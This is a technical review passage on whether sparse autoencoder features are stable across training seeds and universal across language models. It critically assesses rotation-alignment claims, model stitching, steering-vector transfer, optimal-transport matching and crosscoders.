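Rotating the whole stream could not correct the mismatch either. Stable latents point in nearly the same direction in both SAEs and span most of the stream, so a rotation that keeps them in place has little room to move the unstable latents. The same ambiguity would remain between two models even after the correct rotation. Matching by activation correlation might pair latents that are 60 degrees apart, which would lower RSA even if the models themselves matched exactly.

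Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dictionary to check whether shared subspaces can produce instability. Of its 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 point in general directions and 20 lie in one plane. Each artificial activation is the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 features in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

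This result doesn't entirely fit the explanation. If four directions are evenly spaced in a plane, every other direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least about 0.7. So if each SAE had spread even a handful of latents around the plane, nearly all of those latents would have passed the usual 0.7 threshold. The 25% rate suggests that the SAEs placed few latents in the plane, or that many of the latents also pointed partly out of it. The experiment shows that crowding features into a small subspace makes them hard to recover, but a free choice of basis inside that subspace can't be the whole reason. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that their mechanism explains every unstable latent.

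### Crowded latents recur more often

Lim and colleagues tested whether they could predict from a single SAE which of its latents will recur. They computed six statistics for each latent, such as how often it fires and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. One was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They expected crowded latents to be less stable, because a dense region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions.

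Latents in crowded regions were in fact more stable. Ranking latents by crowding alone placed a stable latent above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Activation frequency alone did so 61% of the time, and all six statistics together did so 87% of the time. One explanation Lim and colleagues offer is that dense regions contain important concepts to which every SAE devotes many latents.

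They checked whether crowding predicts stability only because of how densely directions are packed. They applied a random rotation to the other dictionary, which preserves its geometry but destroys the correspondence. No latent then had a cosine match of 0.7 or better, so they labelled the closest matches as stable instead. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance. The check also demonstrates the rotation problem on real dictionaries, because the two SAEs had matched well before the rotation.

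A crowded latent could also pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. To check for this, Lim and colleagues compared activations. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with a median of at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest for the most crowded latents. The matched latents therefore seem to be the same features rather than arbitrary directions from a shared subspace.

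This counts against using shared subspaces to explain why crowded latents recur, but it doesn't contradict what Gerasimov and colleagues found about unstable latents. The correlations describe matched latents. Unstable latents can be far from their neighbours and still concentrate in 500 of 768 dimensions.

### Same direction, different activations

The close link between directions and activations in these SAEs is an empirical finding, not a mathematical guarantee. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly, two latents can have the same decoder direction but never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion but have perpendicular directions.

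Suppose two SAEs reconstruct a model's activations exactly, and each has one latent for English inputs and one for French inputs. If all four latents have the same direction, the English latent of one SAE and the French latent of the other have a cosine of 1 but are never active on the same input. Now suppose instead that the activations always lie along the diagonal between two axes, and each SAE has one latent per axis. The two latents in each SAE always fire together, so the first latent of one SAE and the second latent of the other are perfectly correlated but perpendicular.

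Sparsity makes the second arrangement unlikely, because one latent along the diagonal could replace both. The result still matters for cross-model comparisons, because Lan and colleagues pair latents by their activations and then score their directions. This relies on a connection between activations and directions that SAE training usually produces but does not enforce.

Suvorikova and colleagues also study a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent is removed. If the output depends linearly on the activation vector, this similarity is a product:

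$$s_{\text{causal}}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

Here $\rho$ measures how much the two latents fire together, and the matrix $J$ turns a change in the activation vector into a change in the output. So two latents count as causally similar only if they fire on the same inputs and push the output in similar directions. Their decoder directions can still be perpendicular, because $J$ can map perpendicular directions to the same change in the output.

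Instead of choosing one partner for each latent, they compare whole dictionaries by optimal transport. Each latent receives a weight $a_j$ proportional to its average squared activation, and the weights in each dictionary add up to 1. Moving weight from latent $j$ in one SAE to latent $k$ in the other has a cost, $c_{jk} = 2 - 2s_{jk}$, where $s_{jk}$ is the chosen similarity. A transport plan $P$ specifies how much weight moves between each pair, so that every latent on one side sends out exactly its own weight and every latent on the other receives exactly its own. The method selects the plan that minimises

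$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,a\otimes b)$$

where $b$ lists the weights in the second dictionary. The second term favours plans that spread weight over several partners, and makes the best plan unique. The first term is the distance between the dictionaries. It is a sum over latents, so it also shows which ones cause the disagreement. Soft matching is the special case in which all latents in a dictionary have equal weight.

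The method is useful when one latent corresponds to several. Suppose that a latent in the first SAE splits into three in the second, all with the same decoder direction as the original, and each accounts for a third of the squared activation. Each then has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{1/3}$, or 0.58, to the original, so a matching rule with a threshold of 0.7 leaves the original unmatched. The transport plan assigns a third of the weight to each. The plan can show that a latent has split, but the distance depends on the kind of similarity used. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average cost in this example is 0.85 with activation similarity and 0 with decoder similarity.

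Weighting by squared activation also gives less influence to latents that fire rarely and weakly, as many unstable ones do. But in tests on four language models, Suvorikova and colleagues found that low-weight latents together accounted for a substantial part of the disagreement in larger dictionaries.

### Agreement on concepts that form curves

The circle of weekdays is a concept manifold, a curved, low-dimensional shape along which a concept varies continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes for dates, colours, temperatures and ages in layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B. They trained SAEs with five architectures on that layer. Every SAE used more than the minimum number of latents, covering each shape with many overlapping latents that responded to different parts of it. Among the latents for years, some followed the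 last digit and others the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues used optimal transport to compare SAEs of different architectures in three ways. Decoder directions agreed only weakly, and latent activations on random text agreed slightly better, but without clear alignment. When they restricted the comparison to activations along one manifold, the SAEs agreed strongly. The researchers conclude that different SAEs preserve the same geometry but divide it among different latents, and that SAEs trained from different seeds could differ for the same reason.

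The result is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed because it mixes several architectures, including two whose reconstructions were much worse than the rest. Some of the agreement on manifolds is also unsurprising because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, an SAE that reconstructs well must preserve the geometry of the activations in some form. If the inputs differ mainly in temperature, two good SAEs will almost certainly both respond to temperature.

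They also found that decoder directions are a poor guide to which latents belong together. For colours, days and temperatures, grouping latents by how often they fired together clearly picked out those of a single manifold, but grouping them by the cosine between their decoder directions did not. RSA on decoder directions compares only those directions, so it could miss a concept that two models represent in the same way.

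### Seed-to-seed agreement as a reference

Because SAEs on a single model disagree, a cross-model score of 1 is an unrealistic standard even if the models match perfectly. Suppose that every decoder direction is a mixture of the feature's true direction and noise that is independent between SAEs. Let $c_A$ be the average cosine between matched latents of two SAEs on model A, and $c_B$ the same for model B. If a rotation relates the true directions of the two models exactly, then after this rotation the expected scores are

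$$\text{average cosine} \approx \sqrt{c_A c_B}, \qquad \text{RSA} \approx c_A c_B$$

The RSA formula also assumes that the noise spreads evenly over all dimensions. Lim and colleagues found average cosines of 0.79 between seeds on Pythia-70m and 0.80 on Pythia-160m. With SAEs that agree this closely between seeds, an exact rotation would give an average cosine of about 0.79 and an RSA score of about 0.63.

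The RSA score of 0.195 between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B is far below that. SAE noise of this size would explain only part of the shortfall, but the reference may be lower for three reasons. First, Lim et al. and Gerasimov et al. gave every SAE the same text in the same order, which probably makes SAEs with different seeds more similar, whereas SAEs on different models never train on the same activations. Second, if the noise is concentrated in a few dimensions, RSA falls much further than the formula predicts. Finally, both seed studies match latents by decoder direction, while cross-model studies have to pair them by activation, which introduces additional errors.

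A reference value from one setting also can't be assumed to hold in another. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 34% of latents were stable at layer 4 of GPT-2, but 56% at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where only 1.3% were unstable. The Gemma figure is encouraging because the clearest cross-model result involves layer 11 of the same model. But the cross-model scores were computed with different SAEs from the TopK ones trained for the seed study.

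*Towards Universality* retrained SAEs on the same Pythia model to get a reference for activation correlations. To get one for SVCCA and RSA, one could train a second SAE on Gemma-2-2B with the original settings but a different seed, then run both SAEs through the full procedure, including the pairing by activation correlation and the filters. If the two SAEs had an RSA score of only about 0.25, as Gemma-1-2B and its fine-tuned version did, the 0.195 between different Gemma models would be close to the highest score the procedure can give. If they scored 0.6, most of the shortfall would come from the models or from errors in pairing features between them.

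## Fitting the rotation directly and testing transfer

If a rotation relates two models, we should be able to find it, apply it to one model's activations, and then use the other model's SAE on them. This test needs only one SAE, so it avoids the pairing errors and the disagreement between separately trained SAEs. McCann, an independent researcher, ran the test and concluded that separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates.

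### McCann's experiment

McCann used models of two sizes. The smaller ones are two-layer toy transformers with 104,448 parameters and a 64-dimensional residual stream, trained to track nested brackets. One group of five shares frozen input and output weights, and another group of five shares no weights. The larger ones are nine public Pythia-70m models with different seeds and 512-dimensional residual streams.

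For each pair of models, McCann recorded both sets of activations on the same tokens, subtracted their means, and used Procrustes alignment to rotate the second set onto the first. The first model's SAE then tried to reconstruct the second model's activations, with and without the rotation. The score is the explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

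A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$ for every token scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

| Models compared | EV without rotation | EV with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models with shared input and output weights | negative at all internal sites | 0.976 to 0.990 |
| Toy models with nothing shared | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
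| Pythia-70m, steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one run | −0.86 | 0.73 |

The ranges cover different sites in the network. In the comparison of Pythia seeds, the average score without rotation was negative at every site from the output of layer 2 onward. With rotation, the toy models came within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own model. The last row comes from one layer of one model, which McCann acknowledges is a single data point.

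### What the recovered scores measure

McCann describes no separate tokens for scoring, and so probably fitted and tested the rotation on the same batch. This is unlikely to matter much for Pythia, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, while the Pythia data consist of 65,536 tokens with 512 values each. If the activations of two models were unrelated and varied equally in all directions, a rotation fitted to that many tokens would reach a Procrustes score of less than 0.1. Overfitting could raise the score more if McCann fitted the rotation to a smaller batch.

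A more serious problem is that explained variance compares the SAE's output with its input, the rotated activations, and not with the first model's activations on the same tokens. An SAE can therefore score well on any input with roughly the right distribution. In one of McCann's controls, random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the toy activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, almost as high as the rotated activations. A high score shows that the rotation has lined up the directions in which the two sets of activations vary most, but it is weak evidence that the activations match on individual tokens.

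Even a rotation fitted after shuffling one model's tokens might produce this recovery. Procrustes alignment gives the most weight to directions with large variance, so the rotation would still tend to map one model's leading directions onto the other's. Repeating the experiment with shuffled tokens would show how much of the recovery depends on a real correspondence. Subtracting the means could also account for part of the recovery. If the test without rotation left each model's mean in place, the difference in means alone could make the score negative.

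McCann doesn't report the most direct measure, which is the distance remaining between the rotated activations and the first model's activations. The next best evidence is how similarly the latents fire, which McCann measured by applying one SAE to both models and correlating each latent's activations across the same tokens. On Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 without rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it, depending on the site. In the toy models with shared weights, it was 0.03 to 0.51 without rotation and 0.27 to 0.74 with it.

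These correlations do depend on matching tokens, so they are good evidence that the rotation captures something real. But the test uses the same SAE for both models, so perfectly aligned activations would give a correlation of 1. At a correlation of 0.44, a latent's activity in one model predicts only about a fifth of the variance of its activity in the other. Small alignment errors can change whether a latent fires at all, so this measure may be too strict. Still, the Pythia results don't support McCann's conclusion that rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds.

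The symmetry of the residual stream requires the same rotation at every layer. So if one model were a rotated copy of another, a rotation fitted at layer 2 would also work at layer 5. McCann fits a separate rotation at each of seven sites in Pythia and doesn't report whether they agree.

### Is the rotation uniformly random?

McCann also claims that the rotations between seeds are draws from the uniform distribution over all rotations, known as the Haar distribution. Part of the evidence is their distance from the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place:

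$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

The trace of a uniformly random rotation is close to zero, so the distance should be close to $\sqrt{2d}$, or 32 for Pythia-70m. McCann's rotations averaged 31.99. They also resembled random rotations in the angles of their eigenvalues, which describe how far a rotation turns vectors in each of a set of perpendicular planes. In both cases, the angles spread almost evenly around the circle.

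The two findings largely coincide, because the trace is the sum of the cosines of these angles, and evenly spread angles force the distance to be $\sqrt{2d}$. Neither finding implies that the rotation is random. For example, the matrix that moves each of the 512 coordinates one place along and the last one to the front is not random, but its distance from the identity is exactly 32 and its angles are perfectly evenly spaced. McCann checked that the fitted rotations are not close to any reordering of the coordinates. However, the same matrix written in other coordinates would no longer resemble a reordering, and its distance and angles would stay the same, because neither depends on which planes the rotation turns.

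The reported p-values of about 1.000 add no support, because any matrix with evenly spaced eigenvalue angles would give a p-value near 1. They come from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and assumes independent observations. The eigenvalue angles of a random rotation are not independent. They repel one another, which spaces them more evenly than independent draws. With 512 independent angles and McCann's reference sample of 5,120, the gap would average about 0.04, but the gaps for individual pairs were between 0.007 and 0.010.

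If two models match up to a rotation, it would be unsurprising for the fitted rotation to look random, since the models' random starting weights have no preferred directions. But Procrustes alignment would also return a uniformly random rotation if the two sets of activations had nothing in common and varied equally in all directions. A random-looking rotation is therefore compatible with both a perfect match and no match at all.

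### Decoder directions that match without a rotation

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between seeds. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and compared their decoder directions without aligning them. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match in the other dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine of the best match was 0.91 to 0.93.

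If the streams differed by a random rotation, the second dictionary should be a randomly rotated copy of the first, and hardly any directions would match. In 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine of about 0.16 among 4,096 random directions and about 0.18 among 16,384. Lim and colleagues confirmed this on real dictionaries by rotating one at random, after which they found no match of 0.7 or better.

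The agreement is higher than the average of 0.79 that Lim and colleagues found between SAEs trained with different seeds on a single Pythia-70m model. McCann used ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found less sensitive to the seed. But that finding applies to SAEs trained on the same model, which share a coordinate system, so it can't explain agreement between dictionaries in different coordinates.

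McCann interprets the result to mean that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But an SAE's encoder and decoder work on the same stream, so rotating the stream should affect both. More likely, all the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoders barely changed during training. With eight times as many latents as dimensions, even random decoder directions can reconstruct activations fairly well if the encoder learns to use them. The training set was also small: McCann lists 65,536 Pythia tokens for training and evaluating the SAEs, while EleutherAI trained its Pythia SAEs on 8.2 billion.

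McCann doesn't report the SAEs' initial seeds, so this remains a conjecture. It would be easy to check in the released code or by retraining the SAEs from different starting weights. Another check would be to apply the fitted rotation to one dictionary. The cosines should rise if the SAEs learned the same features in rotated coordinates, and fall to about 0.16 if they only kept their shared starting directions.

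If the conjecture is right, the activations still align, but the experiment does not show that two learned dictionaries match. The conjecture would also undermine McCann's criticism of earlier studies for relying on decoder cosines. That criticism already misdescribes two of the studies, since Bricken and colleagues matched latents by their activations, and Lan and colleagues chose SVCCA and RSA because raw cosines are meaningless across models.

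### Acceptance bars and weights

Before the analysis, McCann set four thresholds, called bars, for claiming that one toy model explains another. The table gives the results for four pairs of toy models with shared input and output weights, after a search for the best alignment of their weights.

| Bar | What it compares | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Output predictions (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
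| Parametric | Weights (largest mean squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Causal | Effects of replacing components (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predictive | Effects of removing components (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

Three of the four pairs met the behavioural criterion, but all four failed the other three criteria. The causal and predictive criteria amount to one test here, because McCann measured both the same way.

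These failures matter because the alignment search included rotations of the stream, reorderings of attention heads and neurons, and other changes that leave a network's behaviour the same, so a successful search would have brought the weight difference to zero if one toy model were an exact copy of another in rotated coordinates. McCann also tried to align both weights and activations with one rotation, but every weighting of the two goals did worse on both than aligning the weights alone. McCann's explanation is that several sets of weights can produce the same activations up to a rotation. That is possible, and some of the weight difference comes from attention heads that the model doesn't use. But the low correlations in the causal test suggest that the models also divide the computation differently among their components. The evidence favours the view that the models have similar activations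 but are not rotated copies of one network.

### Steering vectors in the wrong coordinates

McCann built steering vectors from the difference between average activations on two kinds of input and applied them, without rotation, to models trained from other seeds. In the toy models, a vector for bracket depth worked equally well in the other models, probably because the shared output weights fix that direction. A vector for suppressing the "invalid" signal needed about four times the strength there. A third vector, for closing brackets, had no effect in its own model at low strength but lowered accuracy by 0.18 in the others.

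On Pythia, where the seeds share no weights, McCann tested vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers. All three changed the other seeds' predictions more than those of the model they came from, by a factor of 1.8 to 10. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer and describes it as a reversal of sign. But the Pythia measure is the KL divergence between predictions, which is never negative, so it can't show whether a vector pushes another seed in the opposite direction. A random vector of the same length might have a similar effect, and would have been a useful control.

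To test the rotation claim, one would rotate the vectors first and see whether they regain their intended effect. McCann's paper recommends this procedure and lists the prediction as qualitatively confirmed, although it reports only unrotated vectors. McCann's blog post *Features of SAEs are universal* is more cautious, listing the same prediction among those that could prove the account wrong.

### Stitching models of different widths

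No square rotation exists between streams of different widths, so researchers need a more general map. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use affine maps, which multiply an activation vector by a matrix and add an offset. For each pair of models $A$ and $B$, they train one map $\mathcal{T}_\uparrow$ from the smaller model $A$ to the larger model $B$ and another, $\mathcal{T}_\downarrow$, back from $B$ to $A$. The loss penalizes errors in predicting the other model's activations on the same token and in recovering the original activations after applying both maps.

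Stitching tests such a map by running the first layers of one model, converting the activations with the map, and feeding them into the later layers of the other model. Stitching GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a next-token loss of 3.08, no better than the small model alone (3.07) and worse than the medium one (2.77). Stitching Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B gave a loss of 3.28, clearly worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

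To transfer an SAE from $A$ to $B$, Chen and colleagues convert $B$'s activations down, apply the SAE, and convert the reconstruction back up:

$$\mathrm{SAE}_B(h) = \mathcal{T}_\uparrow\big(\mathrm{SAE}_A(\mathcal{T}_\downarrow(h))\big)$$

Because both maps are affine, the result is an SAE. The matrix of $\mathcal{T}_\uparrow$ converts the decoder directions, and the matrix of $\mathcal{T}_\downarrow$ converts the encoder. With an exact rotation, the two matrices would be transposes of each other and the angles between decoder directions would stay the same, but a general affine map can change those angles.

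The table shows how well the SAEs work before and after transfer. The added loss is the increase in the model's next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Models | EV before | EV after | Added loss before | Added loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
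| Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred SAEs do better than random ones but much worse than the originals. Chen and colleagues point out that a transferred SAE can only use as many dimensions of the larger stream as the smaller stream has. This limit explains little of the gap for GPT-2, where converting the medium model's activations to the small model's space and back, without an SAE, adds only 0.04 to the loss. The SAE adds 0.08 in its own model, but the two steps together add 0.96, so the converted activations must differ from the small model's own in ways that make the SAE reconstruct them poorly. For Gemma, by contrast, the separate increases of 0.30 and 0.50 almost add up to the combined 0.85.

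Transferred SAEs are still useful as a starting point for training. When Chen and colleagues continued training them on Pythia-160m, the SAEs reached explained variances of around 90% with 30–50% less computation than randomly initialized SAEs, even including the computation used to fit the maps. The transferred SAEs' decoder directions also moved less during training, so many must have started close to where they ended up.

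Probes (linear classifiers that predict a property from the activations) transferred better than whole SAEs. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe from Pythia-70m performed about as well on converted activations from Pythia-160m as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Without retraining, probes on a few SAE latents also did better than random latents, but they did poorly on datasets about programming languages and human languages.

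### Steering through a linear map

Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors that make a Gemma model answer in another language. The vector for each language is the average activation on text in that language minus the average on English text. For seven of the 20 languages, the table gives the percentage of 163 prompts answered in that language.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
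|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss in transfer ranged from almost nothing to nearly everything, depending on the vector. Vectors for languages that are more common in web text tended to transfer better, as we would expect, because the maps minimise the average error over such text and errors on rare languages hardly affect that average. The 9B model's own French and Hungarian vectors scored oddly low, given how well the corresponding vectors work in the 2B model, so the 9B model is a poor baseline for some languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred less well, possibly because the maps were fitted on text without the special tokens that chat prompts contain.

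Transfer also varied by type of feature. In GPT-2, latents that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while latents that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Some features may transfer badly because the larger model has no linear counterpart for them, or because the single affine map for the whole residual stream never learned their directions precisely.

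These results are direct evidence that parts of the two feature spaces are linearly related, closely enough that the maps between them can be used to steer a model. Because the maps could also stretch and shear the space, the results are not evidence for a rotation.

### Comparing a rotation with a general linear map

McCann fits only rotations, and Chen and colleagues report only affine maps, so neither study shows how much worse a rotation fits than a more flexible map. McCann still writes that the best map between seeds is "not merely affine but *orthogonal*". Procrustes alignment always returns an orthogonal matrix, so the orthogonality of the fitted matrix is not evidence for this claim.

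A fair comparison would fit a rotation and an affine map to the same tokens and score both on new ones. Rotations are a special case of affine maps, so the affine map can't do worse on the fitting data. In 512 dimensions it also has about twice as many free parameters, so held-out tokens are essential. If the rotation predicted the other model's activations almost as well on new tokens, stretching and shearing would be unnecessary. If the affine map did much better, the models would be linearly related but not rotated versions of each other, as in the stretched hexagon example.

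The singular values of the matrix in an affine map offer another check. A rotation followed by uniform scaling has equal singular values, so widely different values would indicate stretching. The same applies to a rectangular matrix between streams of different widths. But a least-squares map also shrinks directions it can't predict well, so noise could make the fitted singular values unequal even if a rotation related the shared part of the two streams exactly.

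### Fine-tuned models inherit their coordinates

An SAE can transfer without any map between models when one is a fine-tuned version of the other, because the two start with the same coordinates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, tested SAEs from two base models on fine-tuned versions of those models. For Mistral-7B and a version tuned on mathematics, the cosine between the two models' activations averaged 0.96, and the base model's SAE stayed within a reasonable range on most measures. The SAE's performance dropped significantly for Gemma-2b and a version tuned on Python code, where the cosine averaged only 0.67.

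The Gemma model had been instruction-tuned before it was trained on code, so it was two stages of training away from the base model. The SAE as a whole did not transfer well, but the project found that some of its latents still behaved similarly. The project also cites Connor Kissane and co-authors, who found that a little further training restores SAEs that fail on instruction-tuned models.

Successful transfer to a fine-tuned model shows that fine-tuning has left the features roughly where they were. It does not show that two models would arrive at the same arrangement from different starting points, which the rotation claim requires. Poor transfer could mean that fine-tuning rotated the activations, shifted their mean, or changed the features themselves. Fitting a rotation to the Gemma pair would help distinguish these cases. McCann suggests that fine-tuning involves only a small rotation,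 but did not measure it.

### Crosscoders and universal SAEs

Two related methods avoid pairing latents by giving both models the same ones from the start. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and co-authors introduced in 2024, reads the activations of both models at once and computes a single list of latent values. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared list:

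$$\hat{x}_a = b_a + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(a)}, \qquad \hat{x}_b = b_b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(b)}$$

Latent $i$ thus has one activation $f_i$ but two decoder directions, one in each stream. The streams can have different widths.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains an SAE that takes in the activations of any one model and reconstructs those of every model. The latents must therefore be computable from any one model's activations, whereas a crosscoder computes them from both models together. In vision models, the method found shared concepts ranging from colours and textures to parts and whole objects.

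Both methods reward latents that serve several models, so the existence of shared latents is partly a result of the training. But neither method requires the decoder directions in one stream to have the same angles between them as those in the other, so the decoders are well suited to testing for a rotation.

Let $D_a$ and $D_b$ be matrices of the two models' decoder directions, with one latent per row, and suppose that the centred activations satisfy $X_b = X_a M$ for some matrix $M$. For fixed latent values, the decoder that minimises the squared error is a linear regression of the activations on the latents, so replacing $X_a$ by $X_a M$ changes the solution from $D_a$ to $D_a M$. The Gram matrices $D_a D_a^\top$ and $D_b D_b^\top$ are then equal if $M$ is a rotation and generally differ if it stretches or shears the space. They have one row and one column per latent, so they are the same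 size even if the models' streams have different widths. In that case, they can agree exactly only if the larger model's directions for the shared latents lie in a subspace whose dimension is no greater than the width of the smaller stream.

In practice the Gram matrices will differ somewhat, so the test needs a score and a baseline. It should exclude latents whose decoder vectors are long in one model and near zero in the other, because these describe features that only one model has. Correlating the remaining off-diagonal entries of the two matrices would give a score similar to RSA but without errors from pairing. Shuffling one model's latents would give the chance level, and removing the leading direction from both decoders would show whether the agreement extends beyond that direction.

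It would be even more informative to fit a rotation to half of the shared latents and apply it to the other half. The angles between the rotated directions and their partners in the second half would show how closely a rotation fits, without relying on SVCCA or RSA. The fitting half should contain many more latents than the stream has dimensions, since a rotation can match a small set of directions by chance. The procedure can be checked with a crosscoder trained on a model's activations and a rotated copy of them, which should give almost perfect agreement. Agreement should be lower if the copy is stretched instead.
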